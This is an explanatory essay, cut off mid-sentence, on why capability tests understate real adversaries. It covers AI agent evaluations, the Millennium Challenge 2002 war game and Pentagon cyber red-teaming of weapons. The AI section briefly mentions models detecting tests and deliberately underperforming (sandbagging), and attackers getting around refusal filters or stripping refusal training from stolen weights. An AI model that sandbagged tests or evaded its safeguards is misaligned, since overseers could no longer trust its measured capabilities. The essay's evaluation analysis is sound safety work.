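# When controlled tests understate what AI agents do in the real world

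## What a controlled test can and cannot show

A capability assessment tests what an AI system can do under conditions the tester chooses. The tester sets a task, such as breaking into a practice computer network or answering questions about virology, fixes the rules and time limit, and records how often the system succeeds. Many assessments now test agents, which are AI models that work through many steps on their own, using tools such as a command line or web browser. Armed forces and security agencies ran comparable tests long before AI agents existed, with people playing the adversary.

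An agent's performance depends on its scaffold, token budget and elicitation as well as its model. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and sometimes helper agents. The token budget is the maximum number of tokens (words or fragments of words) the model may read and write on a task, which limits how much computing it can use. Elicitation is the tester's effort to draw out the model's best performance, for instance by rewriting instructions, adding tools or training the model further on similar tasks.

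Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists four kinds of test: multiple-choice questions, open questions that a human marks, practical tasks for an agent with a scaffold, and trials that measure how much a model helps people do a difficult job. Most of these are stand-ins for the dangerous task itself. Testers can't ethically check whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a model's advice, so they check whether the model can pass an exam on the steps involved. For hacking, a common stand-in is the capture-the-flag task, which an agent solves by retrieving a hidden piece of data, the flag. Larger hacking tests take place on a cyber range, a simulated computer network.

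### Who runs the tests, and what rests on them

Developers test their own models before release. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and independent groups such as METR and Apollo Research also test them. In the European Union, a voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can meet their legal duties. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), commits signatories with the most advanced models to outside testing as well as their own, unless a model is similar to one already found safe or no qualified evaluator is available. The chapter gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most tests.

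Outside testing remains patchy. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the UK institute would not get access to the two companies' new models. In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). It did not publish the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later refused to hand over key documents about it. Outsiders will have trouble interpreting results from those tests, because a score's meaning depends heavily on the test's rules.

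A developer may use poor scores on the stand-in tasks to argue that a model is safe to release because it lacks the skill to cause serious harm. Google DeepMind's researchers call this an inability safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. If the scores are too high to support that argument, the developer needs safeguards. Sometimes an unclear result is enough reason to add them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

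Test scores also feed forecasts. A common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The think tank CSIS, in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, cites a May 2026 finding by the UK institute that the length of hacking task that models can complete alone has been doubling every few months. Even a consistent underestimate affects such forecasts. Suppose the true horizon doubles every four months and every test understates it by a factor of four. The measured trend then has the right slope but reaches any threshold two doublings, or eight months, late. Developers set their warning thresholds below the dangerous level to give themselves time to prepare, and a delay like this reduces that time.

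### Why a success and a failure carry different weight

When a system completes a task, it has shown that it can do at least that much under those conditions, and it may be able to do more. Testers learn much less from a failure. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that further training, a better scaffold or a new way of working with the same model might turn the failure into a success, and that no principled method exists for telling whether testers have drawn out everything a model can do. A failure shows inability only if the test allowed everything that a real actor would have.

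*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) likewise concludes that the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst a model could do, so most risk assessments lean towards underestimating harm.

The argument is easier to check in symbols. For a given model, write the score as a function of the conditions:

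*S* = *f*(*b*, *s*, *r*, *t*, *k*)

Here *b* is the time or token budget, *s* the scaffold, *r* the routes that the rules permit, *t* the target and *k* the number of attempts. Let *A* be the set of all combinations that the test allowed, and *W* the set open to a real actor. If every combination in *A* is also in *W*, then

max of *f* over *A* ≤ max of *f* over *W*

Whichever combination gives the best score in *A* also belongs to *W*, so the best score in *W* is at least as high. It is higher if *W* also contains a better combination.

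Consider an invented agent that tries to break into a single network. Its chance of success on one attempt depends on the budget and the scaffold:

| | Basic scaffold | Better scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 10% | 25% |
| 20 million tokens | 20% | 60% |

A tester who can afford only the smaller budget tries both scaffolds and reports a best score of 25%. An attacker who can afford the larger budget combines it with the better scaffold and reaches 60%. Testing each change separately would not have revealed this, because the larger budget alone adds 10 points to the basic setup's 10% and the better scaffold alone adds 15, which suggests 35% for the two together. The better scaffold makes the extra budget far more useful in this example, and the same may happen in practice.

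Repeated attempts widen the range again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With three attempts, a 25% chance of success rises to about 58%, and a 60% chance rises to about 94%. Real attempts are rarely fully independent, since the same obstacle may stop all of them, but an attacker who loses little by failing has good reason to keep trying.

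These percentages are true success rates, which a tester can only estimate from a sample of runs. An agent that succeeds on one run in ten has about a 12% chance of failing twenty runs in a row. More runs will fix that problem, but they won't show how the agent would perform with a budget or scaffold that nobody tried.

Whether a restriction counts as an error depends on what the tester claims. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that a token limit that halts the agent early undermines a claim about its general hacking ability, but not a claim about a particular model, scaffold and budget that states the limit. "This agent succeeds 25% of the time with a million tokens and the better scaffold" is true, but repeating the 25% without those conditions is misleading. *Frontier Lag* (2026) treats any capability claim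 without its elicitation conditions as a claim about a testing configuration, and *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) proposes that developers publish their scores explicitly as lower bounds, with the conditions attached.

### What the argument leaves open

The inequality does not establish the size of the gap, which may be zero. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that the limits of testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists. If those limits were treated as proof, anyone could blame any failure on a lack of effort, and no test could count against a claim of danger.

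The argument also applies only to the best performance. Suppose that 70% of real attempts on the invented network use the basic scaffold and the small budget, with 10% in each of the other three combinations. The average success rate is then 17.5%, below the tester's 25%, even though the best-equipped attacker reaches 60%. A company deciding whether to buy the agent should care about the average, while someone defending a power station should care about the best-equipped attacker's success rate.

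Finally, the test conditions have to be ones that could occur in the real world. If a test supplies a hint that no real attacker would have, or removes the defenders, *A* is no longer a subset of *W* and the score may overstate what the agent would achieve outside the test. A success can also mislead if the agent found the flag in a blog post, because this shows only that it can search the web.

### How hard testers need to try

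An agent's failure at a task in a test is stronger evidence that it can't do the task when the test conditions are closer to real ones, but sources disagree about how close they must be. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI*, developers should at least match the elicitation that relevant malicious users could manage, and also match the tools and scaffolds that ordinary customers will use with the model. Barnett and Thiergart want testers to be better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind's researchers consider always exceeding an attacker's effort too conservative to be a good use of resources, and they leave open how much effort is right.

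Matching attackers' capabilities seems a workable standard when the attackers are amateurs. It is much less clear what a tester should match when they are states, because, as Barnett and Thiergart note, states keep their best capabilities secret. Adding a margin above the best public estimate then seems like ordinary caution. In current practice, testers often don't make the comparison. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 50% on this criterion because its safety framework included a promise to avoid underestimating capabilities, but nothing that tied the testing effort to what real attackers might do.

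The real conditions also change after the test. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) observed that a model might later use other, newer models as tools. The set *W* can therefore grow for years after release, while the published score does not change. This matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters and cannot take them back.

### Capability, propensity and safety filters

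A system's capability is what it can do if it tries, and its propensity is what it tends to do unprompted. A model may be able to write working attack code but never do so without a request, or it may be prone to deceive its users but lack the skill to succeed. Shevlane and colleagues proposed testing capability and propensity separately, because a system's ability to complete a task is weak evidence of when it will attempt one.

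A single score can easily mix up a model's ability to answer with its willingness to answer. Most developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and many add separate software that blocks such requests or the answers to them. Suppose a model would answer 80% of a set of dangerous questions correctly, but refuses 95% of the time. If refusals are as likely on easy questions as on hard ones, it scores 4%. That score is a fair measure of what a casual user would get, but it understates the model's knowledge by a factor of twenty. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) likewise multiplies willingness to respond by an estimate of capability to compare models with and without their safeguards. Refusals can also be hard to spot. Kirgis and colleagues describe models that stop engaging with a task without explanation, which an automatic grader records as an ordinary failure.

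Testers who want to know a model's maximum capability therefore switch the filters off, or use a "helpful-only" version that the developer never trained to refuse. They also do this because an attacker may get around the filters with cleverly worded requests, and one who obtains the model's parameters can remove its refusal training with a modest amount of further training. The European code calls for evaluation teams to have access to the version with the fewest safety measures. That version needs careful containment, and its score does not describe the product that customers use. If a developer relies on outsiders never obtaining it, the safety argument must include how it is protected from theft.

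### Testing an attacker and testing a defence

A red team is a group that plays the adversary to test a defence or a plan. In Google DeepMind's scheme, capability tests establish whether a model needs safeguards, and red-teaming establishes whether the safeguards are good enough. The two can look the same, since both can involve someone trying to break into something, but restricting the attacker makes a capability test understate what the model can do and makes red-teaming overstate how well the safeguards work.

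In the invented example, the tester's best attack succeeds 25% of the time, so the network appears to hold 75% of the time, but it holds only 40% of the time against the better-funded attacker. Testing with a restricted attacker gives a lower bound on what attackers can do, and therefore an upper bound on how well the defence will hold against the most capable of them.

### Suspected causes of underestimation

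Several features of controlled tests could make a capable adversary look weaker than it is:

- A small token budget or a short deadline may end the attempt before the agent has finished.
- A poor scaffold may leave the agent without a tool that any serious user would supply.
- An agent working alone misses the help of a skilled human operator who could redirect it when it gets stuck.
- The rules may forbid the routes that a real adversary would try first, such as deceiving an employee or attacking a supplier.
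- An artificial target may lack the forgotten machines and careless habits of a real organisation.
- A limit of one or two attempts hides what persistence would achieve.
- Defenders who know that a test is coming can prepare for it.
- Exercise control, the staff who set an exercise's rules and decide what counts as having happened, may overrule a red team's successes.
- The same staff may cut back free play, the part of an exercise in which the red team chooses its own moves and their results stand.
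- A model may detect that it is in a test and deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.
- A faulty grader may mark a correct solution wrong.

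## Millennium Challenge 2002: a war game whose enemy was put under orders

Millennium Challenge 2002 was a three-week US military experiment with a scenario set in the Gulf in 2007. The general playing the enemy sank much of the American fleet, and the organisers then took control of his forces. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes it as the largest joint experiment the country had conducted, with over 13,500 personnel at 25 locations. It cost $250 million. Real troops carried out landings and parachute drops in the United States, while 42 linked computer simulations supplied the rest of the war. Congress had required both live exercises and simulations.

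The command wanted to know whether US forces could carry out what it called rapid decisive operations within the decade. *Millennium Challenge 2002* (Myers, 2002), by one of the command's analysts, set out the hypothesis that a better headquarters, drawing on pooled intelligence and using diplomatic and economic pressure alongside force, would let the US win quickly against "a determined 2007 enemy". The exercise could test this only if the people playing the enemy were trying to win.

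Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red, the enemy side, which had 90 people. Lieutenant General B. B. Bell of the Army led Blue, the American side, which had 350. Retired general Gary Luck ran exercise control. These details come from *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015), which draws on interviews with most of the senior officials involved. Just before the start, General Buck Kernan, the head of the command, announced that this was free play and that Red could win. Van Riper had reason to want that assurance, because in the previous year's experiment control had told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although Blue's commander never knew where they were.

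### The strike on the fleet

Van Riper played a rogue general in a country that resembled Iraq or Iran. Blue sent him a list of demands with a deadline of 27 July. His secret *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), dated 12 August and released in part by the Pentagon in 2024, explains why he expected Blue to attack whatever he did. Blue had ignored two attempts to open talks, Washington had announced a policy of pre-emption, and a second group of amphibious ships came through the strait on the morning of the deadline. He therefore decided to strike first.

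To stop Blue from intercepting his plans, Van Riper sent the most sensitive messages by courier and had control towers signal to aircraft with flashing lights. Red then fired missiles from the shore, from merchant ships and from low-flying aircraft, while speedboats loaded with explosives charged the fleet. The barrage overwhelmed the ships' Aegis air-defence system. Zenko puts the loss at 19 ships, including the carrier, and quotes Van Riper's estimate that the attack took five or perhaps ten minutes.

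A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare assessed the damage ship by ship and listed major warships and amphibious ships among the losses. Control then allowed only four ships destroyed, none of either type. That is about a fifth of Zenko's total of 19. Jones, in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, relays an adjudicator's ruling that the attack "wouldn't have happened" in a real war. But Van Riper wrote that control reached its number by working backwards from the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [joint task force] to continue the exercise". He found similar gaps between the simulations' results and control's rulings in the air and land fighting.

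### Limits on what Red could do

Red played under restrictions both before and after the strike. Van Riper listed the restrictions and control's reasons for them, and rated how much each would damage an assessment of the concepts. He called his ratings subjective, and he had distrusted the concepts from the start, but he didn't rate every complaint as serious. For example, he thought the biased coverage on the exercise's news channel made only a minor difference.

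| Restriction | Control's reason | Van Riper's rating of the damage |
|---|---|---|
| No significant Red attacks from 21:00 to 09:00, except in response to Blue | Too few staff to run the game around the clock | Significant |
| Set times for Red's ballistic missile launches, with advance notice | Links between the simulations and real-world systems | Significant |
| No interference with Blue's deployment before the start | Blue's inability to revise its opening orders in the interval | Moderate |
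| No attacks on two Blue transport and tanker aircraft | A shortage of computer memory (given for the transport) | Moderate to significant |
| New night rules on 28 and 29 July | None recorded | Minimal |
| No Red chemical weapons | Out of character for Red's commander; later, secrecy rules | Significant |
| Orders to Red's forces that bypassed Van Riper, from 29 July | Red's defences still too strong for the scheduled landings | Very significant |

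The night rule covered half of every day, so Blue could plan on twelve hours without a major attack. Control then kept changing the rule. On 28 July it barred Red's ships from moving at night. On 29 July it let both sides move, but only Blue could start a fight on land. Van Riper counted three changes in three days, although he dated only two. Zenko describes the rule as binding both sides equally, which doesn't fit the 29 July text that Van Riper copied out. Jones makes the opposite error by presenting the ban on Red starting combat as general, when it applied only on land. The command conceded in its own report, in a passage that Zenko quotes, that the changes "potentially provided the blue team operational advantages". Van Riper thought the changes did minimal damage, partly because he thought nobody should use the night-time results to judge the concepts at all.

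Because Blue's deployment was protected, the exercise did not test the larger question of whether Blue could reach the war on time. Red had planned to lay mines and to fire at US ships from unidentified merchant vessels during the 17 days between the last planning session and the start of play. Control refused to allow this, and Blue's carrier and amphibious groups began the exercise safely inside the Gulf. The ruling may also have helped Red, because it put those ships within range of the opening strike.

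Blue also had weapons that would not exist in 2007. Control held Red to equipment that its country could plausibly own, and Red had to document each item. Blue had an airborne laser, which the US still lacked in 2019, according to Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002*. Blue also used the Navy's Standard missiles to shoot down Red's ballistic missiles. The existing SM-2 could not do that, and the first 50 of the version that could were not due until 2008. Van Riper counted 117 fired, 67 more than Blue would have had even if those 50 had arrived a year early. He concluded that nobody should infer anything from the success of Blue's missile defence.

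### The enemy under orders

From 29 July, the exercise director sent instructions for Red's forces directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. Blue had not yet weakened Red's defences enough to land, but the live troops had to land on schedule.

In messages that day, control listed Red's surviving air-defence batteries and coastal missiles and instructed the operators to "illuminate", or switch on their radars, which would reveal their position. Red was to absorb the Blue strikes that followed. If enough defences survived to threaten the landing, control would turn them off in the simulation overnight. A message that evening described "aligning numbers on the objectives" to produce suitable force ratios.

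Zenko adds that the exercise's controllers barred Red from firing on the aircraft carrying Blue's troops, or on Blue's forces during the live parachute drop. Van Riper complained to Kernan, who told him he was playing out of character. Six days into the exercise, Van Riper told his staff to follow the chief of staff's orders, gave up command and stayed on as an adviser for the remaining 17 days.

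In August, Blue's planners found that they could not get favourable odds against the Red troops holding four disputed islands, so control went further and told Red to script a surrender on two of them. Van Riper suggested three possible causes of Blue's difficulty: the designers had made Red too strong, Blue's intelligence had failed to show where to concentrate its forces, or the simulation had left Red with too many troops. Only a failure of intelligence would have counted against the concepts, and the scripted surrender removed the chance to find out whether that was the cause.

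Control also supplied intelligence when the experiment was meant to test how well Blue could obtain it. Red placed its commander in the simulation from 1 August, and Blue's surveillance could not find him. From 5 August control scripted his location each day, until Blue's special forces killed him on 9 August as planned. An earlier plan to raid a terrorist group had been praised at a review as a sign of what the new intelligence database could do. By Van Riper's account, the information for that plan had come directly from a special operations cell within exercise control, and the organisers later worked backwards to connect the plan to the database.

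### The organisers' defence

Kernan and Major General Dean Cash, who directed the experiment, answered the criticism at a press briefing on 17 September (U.S. Department of Defense, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). Kernan argued that Van Riper had treated an experiment as an exercise in winning. The command had 11 major concepts and dozens of smaller initiatives to examine, and it had real troops and aircraft for only a short time because they were also needed for the war in Afghanistan. The large transport planes were available for 36 hours.

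This was also his reason for banning chemical weapons. If an enemy contaminated a landing ground, real commanders would wait for the weather to clear it or land elsewhere. The exercise had no spare days or training areas, so allowing the attack would have forced Blue into a choice that no sensible commander would make. His point about realism is fair, but the concept being tested was speed, so the command needed to know how much such an attack could delay the operation.

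Cash gave a different reason, saying that chemical weapons made no sense for the character the organisers had created. The exercise director had told Van Riper much the same during play. Van Riper objected in his August report that the enemy profile he worked from plainly included using such weapons if Blue invaded the mainland. AI testers face a similar difficulty when an agent finds a solution that the rules disallow.

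The case for restoring the ships is stronger. General Peter Pace, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that a side killed on the first day would otherwise sit idle for the next 13 days. *IX. How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006), a blog that is otherwise critical of the command, quotes him and accepts the argument. Naval Gazing's *Millennium Challenge 2002* (2018) also accepts it, and points out that early Red victories followed by a reset are not uncommon in exercises. Bell, whose fleet it was, told Zenko that everybody learned from the defeat. His side used the lessons to fend off later attacks.

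But Pace's argument supports only restarting the game. After a restart, both sides can still choose their moves, and the second round can still surprise the organisers. Kernan himself said the advantage of simulation is that experimenters can stop, reset and try again until they have the data they need. Control took away most of that advantage when it began giving Red orders on 29 July. Bell's later successes are hard to interpret because much of the enemy he fended off was no longer free to respond.

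The live landings needed a guaranteed outcome, but the command could have run them as training and left the fighting around them out of its assessment. Van Riper took a similar view, writing that the organisers could credibly present the whole event only as a training exercise that perhaps helped to develop some procedures. Cash said at the briefing that, as an experimenter, "I want the concept to fail", and that he worked hard to make it fail. But the concept could not fail, because a surrender had been written in advance.

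### Errors that helped Red

Much of the evidence supports Van Riper's charge that the organisers rigged the game to validate the ideas it was supposed to test, but the simulated sinking of US ships is a less reliable result than the popular story suggests. In that story, a clever general with motorcycles and speedboats beat the US Navy, and embarrassed officials rigged a rematch. The story began with a report in the Army Times on 16 August 2002. Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008) reprints the report's opening, which relays Van Riper's charge.

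Kernan described two faults in the simulation. First, the real amphibious ships had to train in narrow lanes close to the coast to keep clear of commercial shipping. The software copied their positions into the simulated war, so ships that would normally have fought from beyond the horizon appeared just off Red's shore. Second, the ships' simulated self-defence systems had been designed for the open sea and began shooting at civilian traffic in crowded waters, so the staff switched them off. Red attacked at about the time the ships appeared near the coast.

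Van Riper himself reported another fault in how the simulations were linked, which kept Blue's missiles from shooting down missiles that Red launched from aircraft. When the naval expert removed every hit by an air-launched missile, the count of ships lost fell by only one, the cruiser *Antietam*. The recount rules out this fault as the explanation for the defeat, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the fleet had been farther out with its defences working.

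Kernan's explanation has a weakness too. He told reporters that he had not yet had a chance to assess how Red's missiles caused the losses, and Naval Gazing notes that the command's 752-page report doesn't attribute the losses to the modelling faults. The blog also reports a naval analyst's claim that Van Riper cheated by producing forces from nowhere, but considers it slightly less plausible than the other explanations. It acknowledges that it can't settle the matter.

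The speedboats probably mattered less than is often claimed. Van Riper's own report lists small boats among several unconventional assets that "had minimal effects". A reporter at the September briefing said that Van Riper blamed cruise missiles for most of the losses. U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002) also doubted that a swarm of boats could easily have hit every major ship at once, since the ships' movement would have upset the timing and any ship that escaped the first strike could have defended itself. It also pointed out that couriers are much slower than radio. They suit an attack planned in advance, but an army that depends on them will react slowly once the other side begins to move.

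Red also had the advantage of knowing the timetable. Kernan complained that Van Riper "knew exactly when we were going to have to do certain things". Red had some advantages in its opening strike that no real enemy would have had, so the strike is not a clean lower bound on what such an enemy could do.

### What the results can support

Despite these objections, one finding from the opening holds: Blue's pooled intelligence was supposed to warn its staff of what the enemy would do next, and it didn't. Cash said that from the control side he could see the strike coming, and that Blue's commander had some sense of it but the staff had no idea. There had been clues. Van Riper quoted an assessment from 15 July describing Red training that fitted a near-simultaneous missile attack on an important US ship. On 26 July he flew a rehearsal with about two-thirds of the aircraft he planned to use and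 saw no reaction from Blue. The position of the ships and the state of their defences affected how much damage the strike did, but they don't explain why the staff failed to expect it.

The later victory is much weaker evidence. The command's final report, as Zenko quotes it, admits that the organisers limited Red's free play "to the point where the end state was scripted" and that this guaranteed a Blue victory. A victory supports the concepts only if Blue would have been less likely to win had they been bad. The strength of that support depends on the ratio

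P(Blue wins | the concepts work) / P(Blue wins | the concepts don't work)

If control has already decided that Blue will win, Blue wins however well or badly its concepts work. Both probabilities are then 1, as is their ratio, so the final victory is no evidence for or against the concepts. This is a more serious problem than restricting an attacker, because a defence that holds against a restricted attacker has at least withstood some attack.

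Some participants still drew conclusions from the fighting. *Expeditionary Test* (2002), in Air & Space Forces Magazine, relates that the general who led Blue's air component reported major success. His stealth aircraft had faced advanced long-range surface-to-air missiles, one of the harder tasks the Air Force expected to meet. On 29 July, however, control had ordered Red's remaining batteries to switch on their radars and take the strikes. Any success that came after that order is weak evidence of how the aircraft would perform against crews who were trying to survive.

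Other results, such as whether Blue's communications equipment worked, did not depend on who won or on Red's orders. Kernan reported that Blue's commander stayed in contact with more than 400 planners and commanders while flying across the country, losing touch for only about 15 minutes. Van Riper acknowledged that his team could not observe the technical initiatives, and he limited his criticism to the concepts.

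The command did not approve everything it tested, either. DVIDS's *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories*, a preview published before the exercise began, reported that Kernan expected some things to fail. Afterwards he said that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward, and that the new intelligence process and the wider approach to using national power needed more work. Myers agreed, and added that the US could not yet conduct rapid decisive operations across its whole force. These admissions suggest that the organisers wanted more than automatic approval of their concepts. Myers still concluded that the transformation of the armed forces seemed to be on track, but a scripted victory does not support such a broad judgement.

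The Defense Science Board (2003), an outside panel that reviewed the command's experiments, wrote that an experiment fails only if nobody learns anything, even if the concept it tests proves wanting. By that standard, the first days of Millennium Challenge did well. Bell went on to set up at least 20 red teams in later commands, by his own estimate. The scripted phase did worse because it hid where the concepts might have failed. The command released its report to the public about a decade after the exercise, and Van Riper's account came out after 22 years.

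None of this shows how a real enemy would have fared in 2007, and the precedents conflict. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, umpires in a Japanese war game before the Battle of Midway in 1942 cancelled the sinking of several Japanese carriers to spare their superiors' feelings. Japan then lost the battle. Naval Gazing cites the Battle of Bubiyan in the 1991 Gulf War, where helicopters destroyed Iraq's small missile boats. To learn which precedent was the better guide, the command would have had to replay the opening with the fleet over the horizon, its defences switched on and Van Riper still in charge of Red.

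## Pentagon tests of weapons against hackers

In June 1997, hackers from the US National Security Agency (NSA) broke into Pentagon computer networks during a surprise exercise called Eligible Receiver. They played the agents of a hostile state and succeeded even though the rules limited them to tools that anyone could obtain. They only simulated their attacks on the power grid and emergency phone lines. Unlike the organisers of the later Millennium Challenge exercise, those of Eligible Receiver did not script the outcome. The Pentagon has since made similar attacks a regular part of testing new weapons.

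*Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives a detailed public account of these tests. GAO's auditors read reports on selected weapons tested between 2012 and 2017, and interviewed the military's test organisations, the NSA and officials from nine weapons programmes. They found that nearly all the major weapons under development that underwent operational testing in those years had flaws that could let an attacker stop the weapons from doing their job. For secrecy, GAO did not name the weapons, and it warned that developers might fix a flaw before a weapon entered service. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office oversees the tests, publishes new findings each year.

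### How a test works

The armed services' own test organisations attack the weapons, and DOT&E approves the test plans for major programmes. Testing usually has a cooperative stage, in which testers look for weaknesses with the programme's help, and an adversarial stage, in which a red team attacks while military personnel operate the equipment. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes both stages for a new version of the Marine Corps' amphibious combat vehicle, the cooperative one in June 2024 and the adversarial one in May 2025.

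The testers want to know whether the weapon keeps attackers out, whether its operators notice an attack, how they respond and whether they can recover. If the operators notice nothing, the red team tells them about the attack so that it can still observe their response.

A red team may start as a remote user with no access or as an insider with a username and password. It may also start as what the Pentagon calls a near-sider, someone who can physically reach the equipment but isn't authorized to use it, such as a visitor touring a ship. The Pentagon separately ranks attackers by skill as nascent, limited, moderate or advanced. Limited attackers use public tools against easily reached networks, while moderate ones can write their own malicious software. Advanced attackers may study a target for a long time and combine several sources of intelligence. The tests GAO reviewed mostly portrayed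 nascent to moderate attackers, and most lasted between a few days and a few weeks.

DOT&E also runs a programme in which red teams attack the networks of military commands, mainly during the commands' exercises. The command helps decide how much damage the red team may do. In 2025, commands remained wary of attacks that might disrupt the training, and allowed only controlled, low-impact effects.

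### What the teams achieved

A two-person team got into one weapon system in an hour and gained full control of it in a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. The developers of several weapons had installed commercial software without changing the default password, so the testers looked it up on the internet. One team took over the operators' terminals and could see whatever the operators saw. Another displayed a message on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue.

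Operators often failed to notice that anything was wrong. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another escaped detection even though it did not try to hide. When a team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, the operators suspected nothing because the system often crashed without explanation. In another case, an intrusion alarm correctly identified the testers' activity, but the operators had learned to ignore it because it was always red. In one test the operators spotted the intruders and tried to block them, but the team easily got around the block.

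Some of these flaws were already known. One programme had corrected only 1 of the 20 flaws an earlier assessment had found, and the new team used the same flaws to take control. Officials said they had identified a fix and blamed the contractor for not applying it.

GAO picked striking examples, so they do not show how a typical test went. Some weapons did better, including one that kept out remote attackers, though not insiders or near-siders. The times are also less informative than they look. A test official told GAO that the time needed to break a password is a poor measure of security, because the difference between hours and days does not matter to an attacker willing to spend months or years.

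If testers take over a weapon within a day, a two-week limit on testing barely affects the conclusion that hackers can do the same. The limit matters more for conclusions about weapons the testers fail to take over, and for how many flaws remain after developers fix the ones testers found.

### Why the known flaws are only part of the total

GAO concluded that the flaws the Pentagon knows about are probably a small fraction of those that exist. One reason is that testers have only days or weeks, so they look for the easiest or most effective way in and don't try to catalogue every weakness.

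The rules and the setting also prevented testers from using many routes of attack. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, which covers tests on military commands in fiscal year 2023, listed several restrictions beyond those GAO had described.

| What testers could not do | Reason | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Work on one weapon for more than 41 hours | Outside events that cut the test short | GAO |
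| Attack a contractor's corporate networks, which one weapon used | The contractor's ownership of the networks | GAO |
| Attack one weapon through classified networks | Security concerns | GAO |
| Use one weapon's real connections to other systems | A laboratory setting | GAO |
| Independently test the commercial clouds that hold military data | Limited access to the companies' proprietary systems | DOT&E |
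| Fully imitate the most advanced attackers | Secrecy of the intelligence about them | DOT&E |
| Cause severe disruption during exercises | Risk to the training | DOT&E |

The tests in GAO's sample generally did not target industrial control systems, which run equipment such as a ship's engines, or devices without an internet connection, and none covered counterfeit parts. Tests also tended to examine one weapon at a time, although an attacker can enter through a poorly defended system and move to a better defended one. GAO noted in 2018 that the Pentagon had begun to study such effects in large exercises.

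The restrictions often had sensible reasons. Testers had to stop scanning one weapon for weaknesses because even the scan raised safety concerns. The military also can't let a red team crash the networks it needs for real operations. In the nuclear command system, for example, a lack of spare capacity made it hard to run operations and tests at the same time, so DOT&E paid for a virtual copy of some older parts. Testers can attack a copy more aggressively, but the results are reliable only to the extent that the copy resembles the original.

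Some of the obstacles were avoidable. The Air Force has been adding new software in stages to the computer system it uses to plan and direct air operations. In February 2025, testers went to a centre that had both the old and the new software, but could collect no usable security data on the new software. DOT&E attributed this to operational constraints, decisions about how to run the system and inadequate support from the programme office. In its report for fiscal 2021, DOT&E also called for contracts that would let the Pentagon test commercial clouds independently. Two years later the main cloud contracts required such tests, but the Pentagon still lacked the access to carry them out.

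### Two weeks against five years

Officials told GAO that a determined attacker could spend months or years on a single target, and known intrusions support this. In the theft of personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management, discovered in 2014 and 2015, the attackers logged in with a contractor's credentials, installed malware and created a hidden way back in. They stayed for at least 14 months, about thirty times as long as a two-week test.

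Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government attributes to China, has stayed inside networks even longer. In February 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the NSA, the FBI and partner agencies said in an advisory that the group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations. They had seen signs that it had kept its access to some victims' networks for at least five years. It avoided attention largely by using stolen accounts and the tools already on victims' computers. The agencies judged that it was preparing to disrupt essential services in a crisis.

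Five years is about 130 times as long as a two-week test, but the intruders may have spent most of that time waiting. The figure also describes the longest-lasting cases, and both examples involve organisations' computer networks, which differ from a missile or an aircraft. Still, the long stays show that real attackers can learn a network slowly, keep several ways in and choose when to act. A red team with two weeks has to hurry, which makes it easier to notice, and it will miss any weakness that takes a month of quiet observation to find. Short tests therefore limit human attackers much as small token budgets limit AI agents.

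DOT&E has tried to close part of this gap with what it calls persistent cyber operations, in which red teams stay on military networks for far longer than the one or two weeks of an ordinary exercise or test. In one operation in fiscal 2023, which lasted about six months, three red teams worked in several regions, chose targets based on real intelligence, and handed the access they gained to the teams playing the enemy in two exercises. According to DOT&E, the extra time lets red teams scout more stealthily and find subtler and more widespread weaknesses. DOT&E ran six of these operations in fiscal 2025. They are closer to what a state would do than ordinary tests are, but they examine networks already in use, so they don't replace longer tests of a weapon before it enters service.

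### Did the testers have unfair help?

Some programme officials thought the tests made their weapons look more vulnerable than they were. Officials from one programme told GAO that testers received more information and access than an adversary would have. Officials from another complained that testers had asked for detailed information about the weapon's design. They thought a test was unrealistic if the programme office had to show the attackers where the weak spots were.

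Unrealistic help can indeed make a test overstate the danger. The chance of a damaging attack has two parts:

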